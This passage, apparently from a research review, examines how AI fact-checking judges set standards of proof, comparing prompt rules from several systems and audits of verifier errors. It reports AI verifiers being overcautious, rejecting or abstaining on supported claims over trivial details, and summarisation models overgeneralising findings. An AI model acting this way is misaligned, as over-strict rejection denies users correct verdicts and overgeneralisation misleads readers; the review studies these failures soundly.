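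*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 432 people. The people and the models rated one-sentence findings, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", on five-point scales. Psychologists rated the generic findings as applying less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 points, and biomedical researchers did so by 0.48 points. Both models rated them as applying more widely than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 0.53 points.

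Both models also rated the generic findings as more credible than laypeople did, by 1.05 and 0.69 points. In a judge, reading a generic claim more broadly would increase the evidence it needs, but finding it more credible would make the judge more likely to accept it. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger, because the models weren't checking the findings against evidence.

### Two definitions of support

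A judge that reads the claim correctly still needs a test of whether the evidence supports it. Textual entailment and attribution are two such tests, and both rely on an ordinary reader's judgement rather than strict logic.

In *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006), a text entails a second statement, the hypothesis, if a typical reader of the text would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The classical definition is stricter and requires the hypothesis to be true in every possible situation in which the text is true. One text in the paper mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. Under the paper's definition, this text entails that he died in 1993, even though he could in theory have been wounded then and died the following year.

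The text must still support every part of the hypothesis. A text that calls Time Warner the world's largest media and internet company does not entail that Time Warner is the world's largest company.

Rashkin and colleagues count a statement *s* as attributable to a source *P* if a listener would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". In the full definition, *s* must make sense on its own once the time is known, and *P* is a set of passages from a larger collection. No single passage has to state *s*, because the listener can reason across several. In their example, a text gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A listener can attribute a total of 558 minutes to the text, but has to add the times and know which films make up the trilogy.

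Under both entailment and attribution, a source must cover every case only if the claim does. The Portmule trial supports "Some delivery robots reduce the distance nurses walk" under both definitions. But a narrow source can't support a broad claim under either definition. For example, "According to the trial, every delivery robot reduces the distance" would misreport the trial.

The definitions also don't settle how to read a plain sentence, and people disagree about it. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007), in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, used the same definition of entailment and discarded 19.2% of their test pairs because annotators disagreed. Usually the hypothesis was more specific than the text, for example because it made an absolute assertion where the text gave only a personal opinion. Dagan and colleagues had likewise removed about a third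 of their original examples because annotators disagreed or the examples seemed controversial. These datasets therefore leave out many of the borderline cases in which over-strictness is most likely to arise, so a program can score well on them and still handle differences of scope badly.

### Scope and authority

Under both definitions, a source can support a claim even if the source is wrong. Dagan and colleagues counted "Two out of three Americans are fat" as entailed by a text that reports it as a government claim. Giampiccolo and colleagues accepted "Hunting endangers seal species" based on a text that attributes this view to opponents of seal hunting. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a study of answers to medical questions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an outdated clinical guideline can fully support a claim that is wrong.

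The scope of a source is the range of cases it covers, and its authority is how much reason there is to believe it about those cases. A source can have high authority and narrow scope, like a national statistics office's figure for one town, or broad scope and little authority, like an anonymous post about every hospital in the country. Peer review wouldn't extend the Portmule trial to other makes, and adding more hospitals wouldn't make its results more believable if the manufacturer published only the favourable ones. In the first triage case, the agent wanted broader scope when it demanded a universal source. In the second, it mainly wanted more authority when it demanded a peer-reviewed or governmental one.

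A vendor's page is good evidence for facts that the vendor decides or records itself, such as its prices and the countries where it sells. It is weaker evidence of how well a product works, because the vendor gains from favourable results and may leave out failures. It is still enough to support a claim that only reports what the vendor says, such as "The manufacturer reports a 20% reduction".

A single study is enough to support a claim about what that study found. If the study is sound, it is enough to support a claim that something exists or can happen. A sound study can also support a claim about what is generally true of a kind of thing, if the cases it covers are typical of that kind and no comparable study has conflicting results. The main doubt about such a claim is whether the result would recur elsewhere.

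Peters and colleagues asked participants how best to report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Of the human respondents, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". One explained that the result was "1 research finding of 1 study", unlike a conclusion that draws together all the evidence. ChatGPT-5 chose the second wording 52% of the time.

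Sometimes a judge is right to require official or peer-reviewed sources. If the claim is that a regulator has approved a drug, the regulator's own record settles it. If the claim is that a treatment works, testimonials are not enough, because some patients would have recovered without it. A controlled comparison can separate those recoveries from the treatment's effect, and medical journals are the natural place to look for one. A higher standard is also reasonable if every available source profits from the answer, if credible sources disagree, or if acting on a false claim would have serious consequences. In each case, the judge can name a weakness that a better source would remedy.

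### The case for strictness

A strict judge guards against the common error of turning a narrow finding into a broad claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original scientific texts to see how often generalised conclusions appeared in each. They called a conclusion generalised if it contained a generic statement, described a result in the present tense or recommended an action.

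Peters and Chin-Yee gave ChatGPT-4o a simple prompt to summarise 100 medical abstracts. Generalised conclusions appeared in 20 of the abstracts and 65 of the summaries, an excess of 45 percentage points. Across three prompts, the excess was 45 to 60 points for ChatGPT-4o, 26 to 67 for DeepSeek and 56 to 73 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. It was much lower for Claude models, at -1 to 20 points. Overall, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion.

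Human experts widened the findings far less than the models did. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion.

In one example, researchers had found that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without certain other treatments. LLaMA 3.3 70B generated the claim that the drug was an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease, leaving out the doses, duration and other treatments.

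Language models write many of the reports that fact-checking agents check. When a report's only evidence for a broad claim is a narrow study, the model that wrote it may well have left out the study's limits. A lenient judge could then miss the error by reading the claim as a generic, which allows exceptions, and treating every contrary result as an exception. Readers can't be relied on to supply the missing limits either, since laypeople take generic findings to apply more widely than researchers in psychology and biomedicine do.

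Some later work strengthens this case. *SciZoom* (2026) compares abstracts on machine learning and language processing from before and after the spread of language models. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "prove" stayed almost level. Language models may have caused this change by removing expressions of doubt, though the comparison doesn't prove it. If they did, the sources an agent reads may sound more certain than the findings justify. *Cherry-pick Override* finds that model judges can also be too ready to take a side, using neutral verdicts less than their instructions allow.

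But how often models widen claims depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues had 14 models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and attach an exact quotation to each claim. Another model then judged whether the quotations supported the claims. The results for all 14 models add up to 7,049 claims with an accurate quotation. Of these, 115 (1.6%) applied a statement to too broad a group of patients, and 293 (4.2%) overstated its strength, for example by turning "should" into "must". The most common fault, found in 2,725 claims (39%), was adding a detail that the quotation didn't contain. For instance, one answer gave the week of pregnancy at which to start taking aspirin, but its quotation gave only the dose and the purpose.

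These figures are consistent with the higher rates for summaries. The judge assigned each faulty claim to a single type, so some claims counted as having added details may also have been too broad. The models were also less likely to broaden claims in this task, because guidelines already contain general recommendations and the models had to quote them.

The rates for summaries measure only the wording of conclusions, not their truth. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, and they write that generic statements are not always a problem. More than half of the 200 original abstracts in their full set already contained a generalised conclusion.

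One study found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat. A summary stating that coffee "does not" significantly increase these heartbeats counts as an overgeneralisation, but it may well be true. The change of tense is a fair objection if the reader asked for a faithful summary. Someone checking whether the claim is true has reason to look for other studies, but not to reject the claim just because its tense has changed.

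### Which rejections this defends

The evidence on overgeneralisation justifies a judge's refusal to call a universal claim true based on a few studies, or a generic claim true based on one unusual group. It also justifies rejecting a recommendation based only on a descriptive finding, or a claim that omits a limit on dose, duration or patient group that could change the result.

A judge is also right to reject a claim for an unsupported detail if it has seen enough of the source. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a further search of the guideline sections the models had read found full support for 2,453 of the 2,725 claims with added details. A judge that sees only a short excerpt should therefore get the surrounding text before it answers Unknown.

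The same evidence doesn't justify rejecting a claim about what "some" products do, or what products "can" do, just because the source covers only one product. It also doesn't justify rejecting a generic claim just because there is an exception or because no source covers every case. Nor does it support always requiring peer-reviewed sources. The texts that Peters and Chin-Yee used came from leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *The Lancet*, and the models still stated the findings more broadly than the texts did.

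*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) partly addresses this problem by instructing its judge to match the population or scope of the evidence to that of the claim, and to mark a passage as partial if it establishes only some of what the claim asserts. The judge must also preserve "quantifier scope", which works for claims with "all" or "some" but gives little guidance for a generic claim that has no quantifier.

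When the evidence is narrower than the claim, a judge can also state a narrower claim that the evidence supports. Wadden and colleagues had their annotators rewrite each mismatched claim to fit its evidence, and suggest that fact-checking systems do the same. The claim about teaching hospitals became one about gynaecological cancer care. For the delivery robots, the agent could leave the general claim as Unknown and add that the Portmule reduced the distance nurses walked in 12 hospitals. A hospital considering buying one would learn much more from that than from Unknown alone.

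## How written instructions set the standard of proof

How much evidence a judge requires depends partly on its prompt, the written instructions it receives with the claim and the evidence. Some prompts give little guidance on this. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) is a system that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it. Its judge reads the paper's abstract and must "make an estimation" of whether the abstract supports the claim, contradicts it or gives too little information. The judge has to decide for itself how much support is enough, as Wang and colleagues' agent did.

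Other developers specify how many sources a claim needs, which sources count and how closely a source's wording has to match the claim. Their rules differ enough to produce different verdicts from the same evidence.

### What four sets of instructions require

Some of the most detailed rules come from Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DailyReport*, a benchmark that scores search agents on 150 everyday research tasks. To check the agents' answers, a model first turns each factual claim into one or more yes-or-no questions. A fact-checking agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash then searches the web and answers each question True, False or Unknown. Its main rules on sources are:

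- A verdict of True needs two independent web pages that support the claim, and a verdict of False needs two that contradict it.
- If two pages are hard to find, at least one page must come from an official agency or authoritative organisation.
- If only one page is relevant and the others don't mention the matter, "the conclusion of that web page shall prevail".
- Several slightly less authoritative sites can overrule the most authoritative one.

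These rules can conflict. A lone page from an ordinary company doesn't meet the requirement for an official source, but it is sufficient under the rule about lone pages. The prompt doesn't rank the rules, so the agent could reasonably answer either True or Unknown.

Han and colleagues also tell the agent to prefer official media, government agencies, authoritative encyclopaedias, well-known news organisations and "large forums". The agent must not add its own inferences when it compares a page with the claim. Any difference between two numbers with the same number of digits counts as an error, so 110 does not confirm 100, but rounding 100.1 to 100 is acceptable. The same standard applies to ranges.

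The agent then combines its answers. It labels the claim True only if every answer is True, and False if any answer is False. If at least one answer is Unknown and none is False, it labels the claim Unknown.

Han and colleagues use a much looser prompt to check an answer's own citations. Under this prompt, a source supports a statement if the facts "can be fully or partially found in the reference material". The final judge may also see earlier verdicts based on the answer's references, with instructions to treat them as important, so some of this leniency may carry over into the stricter check.

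The prompt in *LLMpedia* allows a verdict of "supported" when the evidence states the claim or the claim "follows directly from what the evidence says". This permits a short inference and doesn't require a second source or an official one. Evidence that only partially addresses the claim is "insufficient". The prompt gives three worked examples to reinforce its rule that evidence doesn't refute a claim by failing to mention it.

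The prompt can omit source authority because a program has already filtered the sources. For subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, the program searches a list of 133 websites with quality scores out of 100, and it fetches full pages only from sites that score at least 60. The journal *Nature* scores 95. An unlisted site ending in .org scores 70 by default, but most other unlisted sites score 35. A manufacturer's price list would probably never reach the judge, even if the judge would accept it.

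Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, set a stricter standard for a different job. Their system, Sauron, checks the work of AI personal assistants against records of what the assistants did. For example, it might check that the total in a saved report matches the account data the assistant retrieved. One model investigates and proposes factual statements, each with the location of its evidence. For statements that need interpretation, a separate model call receives only the statement and the cited material, and must decide whether the statement is "FULLY supported by this source material alone, with no extrapolation". This standard allows minor paraphrase but not added facts, unsupported causes or generalisations such as "always" or "never", unless the source can establish them.

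Some requirements cover a whole set, such as "every transaction has a category". When Sauron handles eight or more requirements together, another model call checks that the evidence covers every member of the set. A complete list with a result for each item or an explicit statement that the check was exhaustive is enough, but a few successful examples are not.

These demands are reasonable for Sauron because it has the assistant's full record. A program can check every recorded action and confirm that the assistant never used a particular tool. A web search rarely finds a complete record, so an agent that applied the same rule to universal claims about the world would hardly ever accept one. Sauron also has no Unknown verdict. If it runs out of time or searches before it can settle a requirement, it marks it as unmet and notes that evidence is missing.

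Gaddam and colleagues describe their rules but do not print the prompts. Their verifier gives more weight to relevant, high-quality passages than to weak matches, and its confidence rises when several good passages agree. In the extended version, four personas judge each part of a claim. The Strict Legalist is cautious, the Open Web Pragmatist accepts a wider range of sources, the Causal Skeptic looks for errors in timing, numbers and causation, and the Conspiracy Detector looks for cherry-picked evidence and extraordinary conclusions.

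Each persona's vote has a weight:

weight = confidence × (0.4 × retrieval score + 0.4 × confidence + 0.2)

The last 0.2 applies only if the persona finished its reasoning without an error. The retrieval score measures how well the passages match the claim in wording and meaning, although Gaddam and colleagues call it a measure of evidence quality. A passage from an unreliable website can score highly by repeating the claim. Confidence appears twice in the formula, so a persona with high confidence has much more influence than one with low confidence.

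### One price range under four sets of rules

Suppose the agent is checking the invented claim "A basic parcel locker costs between $6,000 and $12,000." It finds only one page with prices, from a manufacturer called Tarnbox: "Our basic lockers cost $6,000 to $12,000, depending on the number of doors." In a second version, it also finds a trade magazine article reporting that most buildings pay between $6,500 and $11,500 for a basic locker of any make.

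The table gives the verdicts that best fit the wording of each set of rules, but a model might apply the rules differently.

| Rules | Manufacturer's page only | Both pages |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | True: a lone relevant page prevails | Unknown or False: the article's figures differ from the claim |
| *LLMpedia* | Insufficient: one make covers only part of the claim | Supported, if the claim is about typical prices |
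| Sanayei and colleagues | Not supported: the claim extends one maker's prices to all | Not supported: "most buildings" leaves some out |
| Gaddam and colleagues | True or uncertain, depending on the personas' confidence | Probably true: two relevant passages agree |

The magazine article would make the claim more believable to most readers, because if most buildings pay between $6,500 and $11,500, then most pay between $6,000 and $12,000. Under Han and colleagues' rules, however, the article counts against the claim because $6,500 is not $6,000. The agent then has one page on each side, but either verdict requires two. It is supposed to resolve conflicts by looking at the dates and publishers, which could lead it to choose False.

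One manufacturer's price list is weak evidence about the whole market, so Unknown is a reasonable verdict on that page alone. With the article, the claim has fair support as a rough guide to prices. The *LLMpedia* prompt leads to both verdicts, while under Han and colleagues' rules the claim passes on the price list alone but not with the article added. A second manufacturer's page giving exactly the same range would meet their requirement for two independent pages.

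Under Gaddam and colleagues' rules, one persona's confidence can decide the verdict. Suppose the retrieval score for the manufacturer's page is 0.7. The Pragmatist answers true with a confidence of 0.8, and the Conspiracy Detector answers true with 0.6. The Legalist answers uncertain with 0.9, and the Causal Skeptic answers uncertain with 0.6. The votes total 1.19 for "uncertain" and 1.07 for "true". If the Legalist's confidence were 0.7, the total for "uncertain" would fall to 0.96 and the verdict would be true, even with the same evidence and the same four answers.

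### When every part must be confirmed

Han and colleagues' agent can label a claim True only if its answer to every question about the claim is True. Gaddam and colleagues' extended system applies a similar rule to claims joined by "and". It would split "The policy reduced unemployment and increased wages in 2024" into parts about unemployment, wages and the date, and call the whole claim true only if every part held. Under the final-step instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a verdict of support likewise "requires evidence for the whole supplied claim", although several passages can provide it together.

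Requiring the agent to confirm every part of a claim makes sense, because a claim with one false detail is not wholly true. But each extra part gives the agent another chance to miss something. If a claim has *n* true parts, and the agent confirms each independently with probability *p*, the whole claim passes with probability *pⁿ*.

| Chance of confirming each part | 1 part | 2 parts | 5 parts | 10 parts |
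|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

If an agent must confirm every detail before it passes a claim, and it confirms nine out of ten true details, it will fail to confirm 41% of true claims with five details. To pass 90% of those claims, it would have to confirm about 98% of the details.

The parts are rarely independent in practice. If one page has the evidence for all five, the agent tends to confirm or miss them together, and the pass rate can reach 90%. If the agent never misses more than one part of the same claim, the rate falls to 50%.

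Requiring two sources for each part makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of finding each source, again independently. A claim with five parts then needs ten successful searches and passes only 35% of the time.

The rule does protect against false claims. Suppose one of the five parts is false, and the agent mistakenly confirms a false part 10% of the time. If the agent must confirm all five parts, it will accept the claim about 7% of the time. If it needed to confirm only three, it would accept 99% of wholly true claims, but also 95% of those with one false part.

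A better way to reduce the loss is to report a verdict on each part, so that one missing detail doesn't hide four confirmed ones. Han and colleagues partly do this by splitting answers into single facts, down to the individual cells of a table. But if checking a claim takes more than one step, they may divide it into several questions, and one unanswered question still makes the claim Unknown.

### The standards that people work to

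Human annotators and fact-checkers also have written rules, but these leave more to judgement. Thorne and colleagues asked FEVER's annotators whether the sentences they had selected alone gave them strong reason to believe the claim was true or false. "Strong reason" is a demanding standard, but it doesn't require a sentence that repeats the claim, and it allows ordinary inferences about what words mean.

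A judge can be stricter than these annotators even when given the same sentences. Pavlíček and colleagues describe two claims from FEVER 2.0, a later dataset, that use "started living" to mean "was born". The annotators accepted this meaning, but the judge treated the phrase as ambiguous and abstained.

Many professional fact-checking organisations have signed the code of principles of the International Fact-Checking Network. Under the code, they check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one source is relevant. Han and colleagues have a similar rule, which requires two pages but makes an exception for a single one.

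Under the code, by contrast, fact-checkers should prefer primary sources, meaning those closest to the facts. For the price of a Tarnbox locker, the primary source is Tarnbox. A government website or an encyclopaedia that repeated the price would be secondary, even though it might look more authoritative. Fact-checkers can use Tarnbox as a source despite its commercial interest, but the code has them tell readers about any interest that could affect a source's accuracy.

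The fact-checking website Snopes rates a claim "Unproven" when the available evidence neither proves nor disproves it. This rating is close to Unknown, but Snopes doesn't have to use it whenever a detail is missing or wrong. It can rate a claim "Mostly True" if the main points are right and a minor detail is not, or "Mixture" if the claim has significant true and false elements. An agent limited to true, false and Unknown has no such option. Under Han and colleagues' rules, a claim with four confirmed parts and one unconfirmed part gets the same label as a claim for which the agent found no evidence.

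### What happens when the wording changes

The largest measured effect of changing a verifier's prompt comes from *Beyond Verdicts*, by Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026). They tested three models on 84 false health claims that misrepresented real studies. The models received either the full text of the study or selected passages, with either a short prompt or a detailed one with explicit fact-checking instructions. Each figure below is an average over three runs, with the short-prompt result first.

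| Model and evidence | Not enough information | "Incorrect" (the right verdict) | "Correct" (a false acceptance) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, full study | 47% → 10% | 33% → 75% | 21% → 16% |
| GPT-5, passages | 38% → 12% | 42% → 69% | 19% → 19% |
| Qwen3-32B, full study | 30% → 3% | 40% → 73% | 31% → 24% |
| Qwen3-32B, passages | 40% → 3% | 32% → 77% | 28% → 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full study | 46% → 16% | 20% → 45% | 32% → 39% |
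| Claude Opus 4.7, passages | 17% → 22% | 35% → 48% | 49% → 27% |

In five of the six comparisons, the models abstained much less with the detailed prompt. The verdicts that replaced "not enough information" were mostly right. But with the detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 also accepted more false claims when it read the full studies.

The experiment shows that prompts can greatly change how often a model abstains, but none of the claims was true, so it doesn't show that a detailed prompt reduces false rejections. As Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge, a model that tended to answer "Incorrect" regardless of the evidence would also score well. They also changed the whole prompt at once, so the results can't show which instruction made the difference.

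Changing a single instruction can also improve the evidence a model provides. Zhang and colleagues first asked models answering medical questions to support each claim with a "SHORT verbatim passage". In a second run, they asked for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes". The share of fully supported claims rose for all 14 models, by an average of 11.3 percentage points, and the quotations became 27% longer on average. The standard for judging the answers stayed the same, so the gain came from better evidence. A fact-checking agent might also benefit from an instruction to collect evidence for every part of a claim before passing it to the judge.

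Other claims about the effect of instructions have less evidence behind them. *LLMpedia* asserts that without its rule about silence, a judge would confuse missing evidence with contradiction and inflate the rate of false claims. This is plausible, but the paper reports no comparison with a prompt that lacks the rule. A program that searches the judge's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient", so the judge sometimes broke the rule despite the worked examples. This figure doesn't show how often the judge would have made the mistake without the rule.

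Han and colleagues compared four models as judges but did not test different wordings of their source rules. Gaddam and colleagues report that their basic system abstained on about 70% of claims in LIAR, a set of short political statements, and their extended system on 82%. The extended system added a cautious persona and required every part of a compound claim to hold, which would be expected to increase abstention. But Gaddam and colleagues introduced claim splitting, personas and the rules for combining verdicts at the same time, so they can't separate the effects. They attribute much of the abstention to poor retrieval from a limited collection of documents, and they also suspect that their small models default to uncertainty.

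When Sanayei and colleagues removed their strict check on whether the cited material supports a statement, Sauron's F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.93 across 860 decisions. F1 combines the share of reported failures that are real with the share of real failures that the system reports. The check helped overall, but the test doesn't show whether a milder wording would have done as well.

Sauron disagreed with human annotators on 65 of 2,586 requirements. In 48 of those cases, it had read the requirement more strictly than the annotators had. For example, one requirement was that a report give a subscription's next billing date as 22 May 2026. The report gave only "May 22", so Sauron marked the requirement as unmet, although the annotators had accepted it.

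The strict wording about extrapolation may not have caused these disagreements, because nearly all of them were about what the requirement meant, not what the evidence showed. Other instructions could have contributed. Sanayei and colleagues tell the investigating model to "judge the text literally" for requirements that describe bad behaviour, and 14 of the 48 strict readings involved such requirements. In the other 34, the model was too literal even though it was instructed to judge the outcome and not to insist on particular wording unless the requirement named it.

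Two systems can also apply the same instructions differently. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that checks the claims in research papers, and compares it with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Both used GPT-5.5, with the same verification instructions and the same limits on time and text. In FactReview, the model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient and whether it counts for or against the claim, and a program then assigns the verdict by fixed rules. FactReview labelled 6.8% of flawed or questionable claims as supported, compared with 15.3% for Codex. It also correctly labelled slightly fewer of the supported claims, 77.6% compared with 81.7%. The fixed rules may explain part of the difference, but FactReview also divides the work among specialised agents, which could have found evidence that Codex missed.

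## Audits of verifier errors and of the labels used to score them

An accuracy score shows how often a verifier disagrees with the reference labels, but not why. Finding the reasons requires reading each disagreement alongside the evidence and the verifier's explanation. Researchers who did this for claims known to be supported found that over-strictness can cause more than half of the errors. Researchers who checked the labels found that human labellers had also made many mistakes, sometimes by being too strict.

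### Supported claims that verifiers rejected

The clearest count comes from a system that checks peer reviewers' remarks about a research paper against the paper itself, which Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues describe in *Peerify* (2026). As one test, they extracted 500 claims from 100 machine-learning papers and had verifiers check each claim against the paper it came from. Every claim should therefore be supported, and any other verdict is an error. The verifiers could choose from four labels:

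- Supported: the paper gives clear and sufficient evidence for the whole claim.
- Partially Supported: the paper supports only a qualified or incomplete version of the claim.
- Not Supported: the paper contradicts the claim, or what the claim describes is demonstrably absent.
- Not Determined: the paper doesn't settle the claim either way. The claim may be too vague or depend on outside knowledge, or the evidence may simply be missing.

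Not Determined is equivalent to Unknown. The verifiers were five language models: OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and two small Chinese models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A retrieval program gave each model ten passages from the paper. On average, 83% of the verdicts were Supported, with a range of 74% to 90% depending on the model and the retrieval method.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues then read 150 of the errors, 30 from each model, and compared them with the retrieved passages and the source passage.

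| Type of error | Errors | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Too strict about a detail | 83 | 55.3% |
| Supporting passage not retrieved | 54 | 36.0% |
| Malformed output | 13 | 8.7% |

In the over-strict errors, the model had the right passage and identified the substance of the claim, but withheld the label Supported because the passage didn't repeat one detail word for word, such as an exact count, a threshold or a reference to an appendix. For example, one claim gave a mean IoU (intersection over union) of 44.91%, which measures how well the region a program marks in an image overlaps the correct region. GPT-5-mini did not confirm the exact figure, so it answered Not Determined. Another claim was that the researchers had tested a list of techniques for compressing a model's cache under five settings. GPT-5-mini answered Partially Supported because it treated the list as incomplete.

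Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues consider these verdicts stricter than their label definitions were meant to produce. But the definitions may have encouraged this strictness, because Supported requires evidence for the whole claim and Partially Supported is an obvious label for a cautious model to choose when there is a small doubt.

If 17% of verdicts were wrong and 55% of those errors were over-strict, the models rejected roughly 9% of supported claims through over-strictness. This estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the share of over-strict errors runs from about 47% to 63%, and because the sample weights every model equally. With one of the better retrieval methods, o4-mini made 48 errors and Qwen3-8B made 93, so o4-mini's errors count about twice as much in the sample as they would in a random one.

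Most of the over-strict errors received the label Partially Supported. Not Determined verdicts came mainly from missing passages and malformed output, so anyone who examined only those verdicts would have concluded that poor retrieval was the main problem. In a system without a partial label, the same strictness would produce other verdicts, probably Unknown under Wang and colleagues' instructions.

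### What happened with the right paragraph

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also gave the models only the paragraph each claim came from, which removes the need for retrieval. In another test, they gave the models the whole paper. The table shows the share of claims that each model correctly labelled Supported.

| Model | Ten retrieved passages | Source paragraph | Whole paper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
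| o4-mini | 90.4% | 98.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.2% | 95.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.4% | 86.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.4% | 87.2% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0% | 81.6% | 75.3% |

Giving the models the source paragraph cut o4-mini's errors from 48 to 6 out of 500, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 78 to 70. Better retrieval would therefore fix most of o4-mini's errors but few of Haiku's. The overall figure of 55% does not show this difference between models.

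The results also cast some doubt on the paper's conclusion that fixing these errors doesn't require a model that reasons better. All five models received the same paragraph and label definitions, yet their error rates ranged from 1% to 18%. A clearer definition of Supported might narrow that gap, but Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues did not test one.

Every model did worse with the whole paper than with ten retrieved passages, even though the whole paper always contains the supporting passage. Only Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the source paragraph than with ten passages, perhaps because the surrounding text helped it confirm the claim.

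A test of only supported claims also rewards leniency, since a program that always answered Supported would score 100%. Across the four retrieval methods, Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, 85.2% to 83.1%, because it chose Supported more readily. On 131 factual claims from real peer reviews, which had a mix of correct labels, GPT-5-mini scored 51.8% with the whole paper and Qwen2.5-7B only 25.0%.

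Some of the correct verdicts may have been lucky. The ten retrieved passages included the marked supporting passage less than 55% of the time, but the models labelled at least 74% of the claims Supported, so they must often have done so without that passage. The paper may have repeated the fact elsewhere, or the model may have accepted the claim without enough evidence. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because every claim was supported.

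### Overthinking and exact matching

A system can also become too strict because of how it divides up a claim. In the master's thesis *Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims* (Delft University of Technology, 2025), Chungkham had the small model Llama 3.1 8B label real claims containing numbers as True, False or Conflicting. The prompt's definition of Conflicting included inconclusive evidence, so this label partly took the place of Unknown.

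In one version, a language model first turned each claim into several sub-questions. This raised the F1 score for conflicting claims from 30.6 to 38.8 out of 100, but lowered it for true claims from 41.2 to 31.7. Chungkham read 40 of the errors on true claims and attributed 24 to "overthinking", where the model brought in matters that the claim didn't raise, gave too much weight to minor details, or combined its answers to the sub-questions badly. Another 12 came from noisy evidence, such as similar figures from a different story, and four had other causes.

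One claim was that Senator Rand Paul's 2011 budget "included a big cut in the CDC", the US public health agency. The evidence showed that Paul had proposed a 20% cut. The model answered True without sub-questions. When sub-questions were used, it answered Conflicting because it could not determine whether the cut had taken effect, even though the claim was only about what the budget proposed.

With sub-questions, the F1 score for true claims rose slightly for GPT-3.5-turbo and a small DeepSeek-R1 model, but fell from 43.3 to 37.0 for a Llama model trained for the task. All of these models are much weaker than current ones.

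Chungkham reduced the problem by generating ten answers to each claim and having a second model choose the best. This raised the F1 score for true claims from 33.5 with a single answer to 44.2, and for false claims from 66.4 to 75.3. Both scores rose, so a lower standard of proof does not fully explain the improvement. Chungkham also read 40 claims for which the chosen answer was right but the majority answer was wrong. For ten of these claims, the chosen answer had avoided an over-strict reading.

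One of these claims was that the 1956 Republican platform supported equal pay, a minimum wage and several other policies. One of the majority answers was Conflicting, partly because some quotations in the evidence came from earlier years. Chungkham warns that the right amount of leniency is subjective, and that the labels may reflect the biases of the fact-checkers who assigned them. The second model was trained on labels from the same dataset, so it may have learned those fact-checkers' habits too.

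An earlier audit found far less over-strictness. In *FIRE*, Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) tested an agent that decides after each search whether to answer or search again. They read 135 of its errors and attributed only eight (6%) to strict reasoning. In one, the agent rejected a claim about the "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" because the name in the evidence was "Word-Cross Puzzle".

Dataset problems explained 44 of the errors, including 11 wrong labels and 20 unclear or subjective claims. Insufficient or inaccurate external evidence explained another 30. The rest came from faulty reasoning, wrong facts in the model's memory, claims that needed expert knowledge, and matters of opinion.

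The difference between 6% and 55% doesn't show that verifiers have become stricter. Xie and colleagues counted errors on false claims, which can't be over-strict, and errors caused by faulty datasets. Their agent could answer only True or False, so it couldn't express a small doubt by answering Unknown or giving a partial verdict.

Xie and colleagues also told GPT-4o-mini to be "less strict, open-minded and avoid being over confident", but this general request for leniency did not reduce the model's false rejections. Its recall on true claims fell from 84% to 81%, and its recall on false claims rose from 74% to 77%.

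None of these three audits looked only at Unknown verdicts, as Pavlíček and colleagues did when they audited 33 abstentions.

### When people are stricter than the verifier

Xie and colleagues found wrong labels while looking for verifier errors. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) searched for wrong labels deliberately in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They collected 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, each with a document and a human label for whether the document supported the claim. Four language models checked every claim. If a model disagreed with the label, further model calls assessed whether its explanation was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 claims for which a model had given a well-argued verdict against the label.

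Five of the researchers read these claims, with two assigned to each. They found that the label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. When a model disagreed with the label and gave a good argument, it was clearly wrong only about one time in five.

Most of the corrections, at least about 70 of 117, changed a label from unsupported to supported. Seo and colleagues don't report this figure, but it follows from the number of claims with each label before and after the review. In these cases, the human annotators had been too strict and a model had correctly accepted the claim.

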